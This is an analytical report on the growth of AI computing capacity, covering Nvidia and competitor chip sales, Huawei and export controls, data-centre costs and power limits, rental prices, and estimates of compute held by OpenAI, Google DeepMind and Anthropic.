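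These purchase commitments probably make the growth of computing capacity steadier. If demand falls, a company that has already paid for memory and wafers has good reason to make the chips anyway and sell them for less. A moderate fall might therefore reduce Nvidia's profits before it reduced the number of chips reaching data centres.

### More chips and faster chips

The computing power that Nvidia sells can grow because it sells more chips or because each chip does more:

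growth in compute = growth in the number of chips × growth in compute per chip

Epoch AI's January 2026 sales estimates make it possible to separate the two. The first year in the comparison was the height of the Hopper generation, and Nvidia switched to Blackwell in the second.

| Nvidia's AI chip sales | Q3 2023 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (million) | 0.40 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Compute (million H100e) | 0.34 | 0.83 | 2.37 |
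| H100e per chip | 0.86 | 0.78 | 2.30 |
| Estimated spending on chips ($ billion) | 9.2 | 23.1 | 39.5 |

From 2023 to 2024, the number of chips grew 2.67-fold, but compute per chip fell by 9% because more than a quarter of the 2024 chips were H20s, the slow model for China. Total compute therefore grew about 2.4-fold. From 2024 to 2025, the number of chips fell by 3% and compute per chip grew 2.94-fold, so total compute grew about 2.85-fold. Over the two years, the number of chips grew 2.6-fold and compute per chip grew 2.7-fold, so the two contributed almost equally to the growth in total compute.

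Factories produced more in 2025 than in 2024. Nvidia's sales rose 1.8-fold, from 1.07 million to 1.92 million processor dies, and the compute per die rose 1.6-fold. A Blackwell chip has two dies and a Hopper chip has one, so much of the increase in compute per chip came from putting more silicon in each package. TSMC had to manufacture that extra silicon, and memory makers had to deliver more memory as well.

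The table also shows why revenue is a poor guide to computing power. In the Hopper year, spending grew 2.5-fold and compute 2.4-fold, because customers were mostly buying more of the same chip. In the Blackwell year, spending grew only 1.7-fold while compute grew 2.85-fold. In Epoch AI's estimates a B300 costs $43,000 and an H100 $25,000, so customers paid 1.7 times as much for about 2.5 times the peak speed. (Epoch AI applies one price per model throughout, so the spending figures do not reflect discounts or price changes.)

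NVIDIA's revenue may grow faster with Rubin for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic speed. The company estimates its potential revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity at roughly $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The Vera Rubin figure includes general-purpose processors, more networking and a specialised inference chip from NVIDIA's partnership with the chip company Groq. Some of these products make a system more useful but add little or nothing to its computing capacity as measured in H100 equivalents (H100e).

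Price increases widen the difference further. If prices for the same products were 15% higher throughout fiscal 2028, revenue growth of 75% would correspond to only 1.75 / 1.15 ≈ 1.52 times the volume of goods. Faster chips would push the growth of computing power back up, and how much would depend on how quickly Rubin replaces Blackwell. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation, but this figure describes output on AI workloads that the company chose, so it is not suitable for converting Rubin's revenue into H100e.

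### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google, Amazon and AMD, the main US alternatives to Nvidia, also depend on TSMC for wafers and packaging and on the same three memory makers for HBM. A customer that switches from Nvidia to one of them can save money, but switching does not increase the world's supply of memory.

Nvidia's size may make it harder for other chipmakers to expand. Analysts' estimates in Tom's Hardware suggest that in 2027 SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, and AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google $3.70 to $4.10. The memory for a chip with 288 gigabytes would cost Nvidia about $7,300 and a competitor about $9,000.

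Google is expanding quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents, so each chip was on average about 20% faster. The average of 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip is slightly above the rating of the seventh-generation TPU, which fits with the arrival of a newer model. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i during its fiscal third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that this chip equals or surpasses Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but his claim needs independent confirmation.

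Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in that quarter, 221% more than a year earlier, and expected $21.7 billion in the next. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is still several times larger, but its lead in computing power is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that a seventh-generation TPU costs Google about $12,000, compared with $43,000 for a B300 with a similar peak speed. Google does much of the design itself and pays Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's.

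TPUs are no longer only for Google's use. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic has arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Meta and Microsoft also have chip programmes, but Epoch AI finds that they produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

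Amazon develops its Trainium chips at its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with help from the chip companies Marvell and Alchip. It also continues to use Nvidia chips. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would install 2 million more of them by the middle of 2028. Amazon cannot get enough computing capacity, so it uses its own chips to add to what Nvidia can sell it, not to replace Nvidia altogether.

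AMD sells chips with peak speeds close to Nvidia's, but in much smaller numbers. Epoch AI estimated in January that AMD sold about 114,000 chips in the third quarter of 2025, with a total computing power of 0.2 million H100e, or 9% of what Nvidia sold. AMD had sold 142,000 chips a year earlier, so the growth of about 20% in the computing power it sold came entirely from faster models.

### Huawei and export controls

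Huawei has to use a separate and much weaker supply chain. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its Ascend chips, but many of the large dies on each wafer are defective. SemiAnalysis attributes the low yields to immature production, export controls and the difficulty of making such large dies. It estimates that 653,000 of the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2025 were 910Cs, the better model.

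Huawei's 910C has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so Huawei connects more chips in each system. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, about five times as many as an Nvidia rack, and SemiAnalysis found that the system outperforms the rack. But Huawei cannot make enough chips to build these systems on Nvidia's scale.

Memory is currently the main reason Huawei can produce so much less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets nearly 3 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times Huawei's potential output. By 2028, Chinese memory production should reduce Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to 11 times, while Nvidia's faster chips should raise its advantage in compute per gigabyte to 9 times. Nvidia's potential output would then be about 100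 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

These ratios are much larger than the recent sales ratio. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 18 times as much computing power as Huawei, according to Epoch AI's January estimates. Huawei was presumably still using foreign memory that Chinese buyers had stockpiled before the controls took effect. If so, the controls restrict its production more in 2026 than in 2025, and the 2024 rules took more than a year to have this effect.

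The US government also controls sales of finished chips. It now licenses some exports of the H200 to China, but Nvidia's sales under these licences made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. At $25,000 each, that is fewer than 36,000 chips. Nvidia's forecasts include no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China would give the country more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. It argues for keeping the export controls because sales on that scale would help Chinese laboratories catch up with US models. Actual sales have been far below that volume.

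Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 in early 2028. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months, Horinger would fall to about 3% of it by then.

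China as a whole is less far behind than this site. Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI found that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Some of China's chips are Nvidia's, and much of the stock predates the tightest export controls, so the 10% share reflects past access more than what Huawei can now build.

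As Chinese companies make more HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei's constraint to start shifting by 2028 from memory towards the performance of each chip, because SMIC's manufacturing processes remain at the 5 to 7-nanometre level while Nvidia moves to 3 nanometres. If the shift continued, restrictions on manufacturing equipment would eventually matter more than restrictions on memory. Huawei hopes to get around the equipment restrictions by stacking layers of circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030.

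## What a given investment buys in chips, data centres and power

Money spent on AI compute pays for chips, the servers and networks around them, a building, and equipment for power and cooling. The amount of compute that companies add each year can grow because they spend more or because each dollar buys more computing power, which is called price-performance:

growth in compute additions = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

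This is true by definition, so any disagreement is about the two growth rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a round figure for each. Capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year:

1.70 × 1.30 ≈ 2.2-fold a year

Measured additions have grown faster, by 2.7-fold in 2025 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over three years, annual growth of 2.2-fold would multiply additions by about 11, while 2.7-fold would multiply them by about 20.

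### Why compute grew faster than the simple estimate

Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than chips bought in 2024, much faster growth than the historical rate of 30% a year. Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the computing power of all chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. It was almost flat from early 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year.

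The improvement came from a change in what companies bought. The table sums quarterly spending by type of chip, in constant 2025 dollars. GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia's Blackwell chips as sold in its rack systems.

| Chip | Performance per dollar in 2025 (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Spending in 2024 ($ billion) | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| H100 and H200 | 1.0 | 77.6 | 18.7 |
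| GB200 | 1.7 to 1.8 | 7.7 | 64.8 |
| GB300 | 2.3 | 0 | 64.9 |
| Trainium2 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.8 to 5.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 1.3 to 2.4 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| All chips | | 120 | 196 |

Blackwell's share of spending rose from 6% to 66%. Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper still, but their prices in the data are what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside customer would pay.

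Spending on chips rose by 63%. Multiplying 1.63 by 1.91 gives 3.1-fold growth, which is now more than the measured 2.7. Most of the excess probably comes from the number formats that Epoch AI uses in its two sets of data. H100 equivalents count 8-bit operations, and a GB300 is worth about 2.5 of them. But at a price of about $43,000, the GB300's performance per dollar in the table corresponds to 3.9 H100s, which suggests that the price-performance data credit the chip with its faster 4-bit arithmetic. If the GB300 counts for only 2.5 H100s, price-performance rose by about 67% in 2025, and the two sides of the equation agree:

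1.63 × 1.67 ≈ 2.7-fold

A gain of this size will not come every year. Blackwell chips already made up 79% of spending by the last quarter of 2025, so completing the switch could add little, and the next large gain will have to come from Rubin. Epoch AI's trend for 2023 to 2025 is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. The older figure of 30% therefore looks too low for recent years, but three years that include one very successful generation of chips are a weak basis for a forecast.

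### The cost of a one-gigawatt data centre

Chips are only part of the cost. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The gigawatt here is IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and losses in the power supply.

The estimate is a model of a hypothetical American site that is filled with GB200 servers and draws all its electricity from the grid. To compare the purchase price with the running costs, Epoch AI converts it into a yearly charge that covers repayment and the cost of capital over the life of each asset. The charge is 24% of the price for servers and networking equipment, which companies replace after a few years, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year, which implies that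 about $24 billion of the $38 billion goes on servers and networking and $14 billion on the rest:

0.24 × $24 billion + 0.13 × $14 billion + $0.9 billion ≈ $8.5 billion a year

Servers account for 60% of this total cost of ownership. The site would cost about $13 billion a year if companies had to replace the computing equipment after three years, and about $7 billion a year if it lasted seven.

Electricity is a surprisingly small part. The model assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, a gigawatt then uses

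1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 terawatt-hours

and costs about $590 million. That is two-thirds of the running costs but only 7% of the total.

Other estimates of the up-front cost are similar when they use the same kind of gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* summarises a breakdown by the broker Bernstein that implies a total of just over $30 billion. Mechanical and electrical systems make up almost a third of that total, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for cooling.

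Google's accounts are a better test of the model because they record actual spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports from the company's earnings call that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking, and 35% on data centres. The model's split of $24 billion and $14 billion is equivalent to 63% and 37%.

A gigawatt of GB200 servers holds about 480,000 chips, since each needs about 2.1 kilowatts including its share of the server and network. Together they provide 1.2 million H100e, at a cost of

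$38 billion ÷ 1.2 million ≈ $31,000 per H100e

Chips account for a little under half of that. If companies added 32.5 million H100e in 2026, as in the illustrative table above, the bill at this price would be about $1 trillion. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, which expects total AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion on an annualised basis in 2026.

### Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana

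New Carlisle, the campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 1.1 GW of facility power and 700,000 H100e in the spring of 2026, and Epoch AI puts its cost at $35 billion. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives more exact figures:

| Date | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100e) | Estimated cost ($ billion) | Cost per H100e ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 398 | 300 | 15.1 | 50,000 |
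| December 2025 | 626 | 471 | 23.7 | 50,000 |
| March 2026 | 910 | 686 | 34.5 | 50,000 |
| October 2026 | 1,037 | 818 | 39.3 | 48,000 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 1,925 | 1,746 | 72.9 | 42,000 |

Epoch AI's cost figures for Amazon's New Carlisle site work out to $37.9 billion per gigawatt of IT power on every date, so Epoch AI evidently calculated them from the power instead of finding out what Amazon paid. Their agreement with the estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt is therefore little evidence that the estimate is right.

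The true cost per H100e is probably below $50,000, because that estimate uses a cost per gigawatt suited to Nvidia hardware, while the site runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. At the prices in Epoch AI's sales data, Trainium2 chips deliver about two and a half times as much computing power per dollar as a GB200. The chips in place by March 2026 would have cost Amazon about $4 billion at those prices, compared with $18 billion for a gigawatt of GB200s.

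The number of H100e per megawatt does not depend on prices. Trainium2 provides about 750 H100e per megawatt, and the GB200 provides about 1,200. For the buildings due in 2028, Epoch AI assumes the newer Trainium3 will be used, at about 1,050. If the cost of a gigawatt stays roughly constant, improvements in energy efficiency directly increase the compute that the same investment buys.

### From delivered chips to working capacity

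A company needs land, permits and a power supply before it can use any chips, and construction takes longer than everything that follows it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. At New Carlisle, workers began clearing land in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running 16 months later, in June 2025. The whole campus passed a gigawatt of IT power after 32 months. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was much faster, going from no working capacity at the end of February 2025 to about 280,000 H100e by October.

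Once a building has a roof, crews install the power and cooling equipment, bring in the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this unless satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing. That can be too short, as four buildings at New Carlisle took more than seven months, and two others that Epoch AI had expected to open in June 2026 are now expected to open in October.

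Chip deliveries overlap with the end of construction. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a server maker, which then assembles and ships the servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation, with a median of about one quarter. There is little evidence on this lag. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to earning revenue, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Technical faults can make the lag much longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed the installation of many GB200s for months after cloud companies received them.

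Even a short lag makes a large difference when sales grow this fast, because such a large share of all chips is new. Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, about 16 million by the end of September and about 12 million by the end of June. The operating total at the end of the year was therefore:

| Lag between sale and operation | Operating at the end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share of chips sold |
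|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100% |
| One quarter | 16 | 80% |
| Two quarters | 12 | 60% |

A constant lag between selling chips and putting them into operation lowers total working capacity but not its growth rate, because working capacity follows total sales by a few months. A lengthening lag would slow the growth of working capacity even while chip sales remained strong.

Using a single lag for all chips is also a simplification. Suppose companies install a third of their chips immediately and store the rest for a year. The average lag is eight months, but more capacity is running than if every chip had waited eight months, because the third installed immediately includes chips from the latest deliveries, which are the largest.

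Counting capacity from satellite images could in principle replace these assumptions, but coverage is still too low. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the sites it tracked held 44% of the world's AI compute.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI lists the sites behind the seven-month doubling of the record for computing capacity since August 2024:

| Record from | Site | Owner | Compute (thousand H100e) |
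|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX | 100 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX | 200 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760 |

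By November 2026, Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity of any AI data centre, with 1.11 million H100e, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.02 million, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle leads in electrical power, with 1,037 MW of IT capacity to Colossus 2's 946 MW. That lead is well within the margin of error, since in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

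Ten data points over two years leave the growth rate uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates at random within their likely errors, most of the rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, with a central estimate of 3.3-fold. The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives about 1.4, which matches the 40% yearly improvement in computation per watt.

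In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 may itself keep growing, to about 1.8 million H100e in early 2027. QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa should then reach 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend, but continuing the fitted line to January 2028 gives about 5.3 million, so Hyperion would still be 30% below it. Delays are also more likely than early completion, so a doubling every seven months is nearer to the upper end of what to expect than to the middle.

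### Electricity as a limit

The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026 have a combined facility power of 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. On average they draw 60 to 80% of their capacity, or 100 to 140 terawatt-hours a year. Epoch AI estimates the power needs of all AI chips, including those at other sites, by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks and cooling. The result is comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW.

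More efficient chips slow the growth in power demand but do not stop it. If the amount of compute added each year grows 2.5-fold annually and computation per watt rises 40% a year, companies must connect about 1.8 times as much new power each year as the year before. The 32.5 million H100e in the illustration for 2026 would need about 27 GW of IT power at the GB200's efficiency, while the 96 tracked sites have 15.1 GW in total.

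People who regard power as the binding limit can cite the large cloud companies, which blamed a lack of capacity for limiting their business in every quarterly earnings call of 2025, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. Many announced projects will also never use the power they request. The data-centre research group Uptime Institute, in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), expects companies to build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in use. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open but fall short of their planned capacity. It also reflects more than limits on electricity, since some projects fail for lack of customers or finance.

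Money does not always buy capacity on time. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries", Fitzgerald reports. But the cut was only 3%, and the phrase could equally refer to late construction, late equipment or a missing grid connection.

The opposing view is that companies can pay to bypass the grid, mainly by generating electricity on site, and the costs make this plausible. If the price of electricity doubled, a one-gigawatt data centre would pay about $590 million more a year, raising its total cost by 7%. If the same site were finished and full of servers but had no power, its capital charges would be about $630 million a month. Waiting one month for a grid connection would therefore cost more than a year of doubled electricity prices would add.

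Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest proposals rely entirely on off-grid generation, and that more projects now combine the grid with their own power plants. North America's share of proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Michael Thomas, who runs an energy data company, told Latitude Media that xAI was bringing power online faster than anyone else, even though the cloud companies had far more money to spend.

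A company can get more turbines and transformers by outbidding its competitors, but the industry as a whole can install only as many as factories produce. Higher prices lead manufacturers to build new factories, but these take time to start operating.

So far, the evidence suggests that companies can work around the power problem. A lasting power shortage would eventually weaken chip sales, because cloud companies would not keep buying more chips for long if they could not power them. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, and the company names supply, especially of memory, as its main constraint. Power has delayed individual projects, but it does not appear to have limited overall growth. That could change within a few years if the amount of new power that companies need keeps growing 1.8-fold a year.

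### What rental prices say about scarcity

The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI mentions the figure in passing and does not say which chips or contracts it covers, so it is only a rough guide. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is that OpenAI and Anthropic were signing large new contracts for capacity.

Any rise in rental prices is unusual, because a chip normally loses value as faster ones arrive. The price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 in 2024. For prices to rise while the supply of compute was more than doubling each year, demand must have grown even faster.

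Individual contracts suggest that the shortage was severe for customers who needed large amounts quickly. In a survey by SemiAnalysis in August 2025, a GB200 rented for $3.30 an hour on a long contract, or about $1.30 per H100e. From October 2026, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, presumably Blackwells, with a combined capacity of about 280,000 H100e:

$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

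Part of the difference may reflect the contract's length or services included in the price. But in Epoch AI's model, owning a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $0.80 per H100e-hour, or $1.20 if the servers last just three years. Higher costs cannot explain a price of $4.50, so SpaceX must be earning a large premium for having capacity ready when others do not.

A shortage of chips and a shortage of powered buildings would both raise rental prices, but the price of new hardware helps to distinguish the two. If buildings and electricity were the main constraint, unused chips would pile up and Nvidia would have trouble raising its prices. Some customers instead face price increases of more than 15% for AI servers, which suggests that chips and memory are the scarcer inputs in 2026.

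For a laboratory that rents its compute, a 30% rise in the rental price means a dollar buys 23% less time on the same chip. Its computing capacity can then grow more slowly than its spending, even in a year when chips become much better value for the companies that buy them.

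## How much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use

Most AI chips belong to companies other than the laboratories best known for using them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

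Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates chip use separately from chip ownership because laboratories either rent their chips or share them with a parent company's other businesses. Its figures cover all the capacity available to a laboratory for research, training and inference, including chips that are temporarily idle.

### The five laboratories with the most compute

| Laboratory | December 2024 (million H100e) | December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
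|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 3.0-fold |

DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's, so either laboratory could have had the most compute. Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI. The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain, because SpaceX has published how many chips its Colossus sites contain. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000 H100e, which allows for chips at Colossus 2 that may have started up before the end of the year.

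### How OpenAI's gigawatts become H100 equivalents

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years, and it gave the figures in gigawatts. To convert them, Epoch AI has to judge what kind of power OpenAI meant, which chips it was using and how much electricity each chip needs.

Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that OpenAI meant IT power. If the company meant facility power, the estimate for the end of 2025 would fall to just over 1 million H100e.

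OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last for years, so older chips stay in its fleet. The chips it adds each year should resemble what Nvidia sold about a quarter earlier. An H100 needs 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e:

H100: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,453 ≈ 690 H100e per megawatt

GB200: 1,000,000 ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 1,210 H100e per megawatt

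| End of year | OpenAI's power (GW) | Estimated compute (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips provided more H100e per megawatt. In 2024 OpenAI added 0.4 GW and 283,000 H100e, or about 710 per megawatt, which is close to the H100's figure. This still raised the fleet's average, because the 2023 fleet included older, less efficient A100s. In 2025 OpenAI added 1.3 GW and 1.36 million H100e, or about 1,040 per megawatt. To reach that figure, about two-thirds of the power added in 2025 must have gone to Blackwell chips.

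The growth rates are less certain than the level at the end of 2025. OpenAI appears to round its power figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so its 0.2 GW in 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Its power could then have grown anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold during 2024.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from the company's reported spending on cloud computing and typical rental prices. This method gives 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, about a third above the main estimate for that date, and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, 6% below the main estimate. If both figures are right, OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025, about as fast as the world's stock.

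These totals probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. OpenAI cannot move those chips to research, so it makes sense to leave them out of a measure of the compute it controls.

### Anthropic's estimate comes from a competitor

Epoch AI's main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo that OpenAI sent to its own investors in the spring of 2026. The memo put that capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI was arguing that its larger capacity gave it a lasting advantage, so it had a reason to choose a low number. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

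Anthropic's chips are more varied than OpenAI's. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 took 52% of the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia chips and Google TPUs took the rest, at 977:

1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The exact share of Trainium2 matters little. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

The capacity of Amazon's data centres is evidence for a total of this size. At the end of 2025, the New Carlisle campus had about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, and an Amazon site in Mississippi had about 200,000, probably also for Anthropic. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs.

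Reported spending matches the memo less well. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power. Possible explanations are that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and that its chips were cheaper.

The 5.7-fold growth in the table is less certain than either of the totals used to calculate it. Epoch AI derived the 2024 total from spending and the 2025 total from power, and Anthropic's reported spending rose only 2.7-fold.

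OpenAI's memo still looks reasonably accurate. It predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW a year later. In November, The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reported that Anthropic expected more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the company's plans.

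### Why Google DeepMind is harder to measure

DeepMind's compute is uncertain because it is unclear what share of Google's chips it uses. At the end of 2025, Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, with TPUs making up three-quarters of that capacity. After allowing for chips still waiting to be installed, the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s was in operation.

Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's "ML compute", its capacity for machine learning, served Google Cloud in 2025. But the cloud half includes some of DeepMind's work, because businesses buy access to its Gemini models through Google Cloud. The internal half includes advertising, search, maps and translation as well as DeepMind's research and the consumer version of Gemini. Epoch AI's central guesses are that DeepMind had 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

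3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The first guess is based on a comparison with competitors. Businesses appear to use Gemini less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and probably neither of those companies had much more than 1 million H100e for inference.

The second guess draws on the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2025 Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google pays much less than OpenAI for each H100e because it uses its own chips and data centres, so this spending is consistent with roughly 1 million H100e for DeepMind's research alone. Epoch AI treats the figure as weak evidence because it also includes salaries, data and some unrelated costs.

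SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training and research took 40% of all Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement that half served the cloud, because only 10% would remain for consumer Gemini, advertising, search and everything else. Either the estimate is too high or the two figures measure different things. Google did not specify whether its half referred to power, money or computing power.

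Meta is a simpler case of the same problem. It operated about 1.7 million H100e of its own, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users may have used about half. Meta has said only that most of its 2025 capital expenditure would go to its "core business", which includes costs unrelated to AI.

### Research, training runs and inference

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024. Of this, roughly $5 billion, or almost three-quarters, went to research and development. Denain and Wu's estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of the R&D portion makes it possible to divide the whole bill:

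| Use of OpenAI's compute | Share of spending in 2024 | Share of spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | about 66% | about 50%, including final training runs |
| Final training runs | about 7% | |
| Inference | about 26% | about 50% |

OpenAI's research compute grew even though research took a smaller share of the total. Applying each year's shares to the capacity at the end of that year gives a rough estimate of the change. Compute for research and training about tripled, from about 280,000 to 870,000 H100e, and compute for inference, which serves users, grew nearly ninefold, from about 100,000 to 870,000 H100e.

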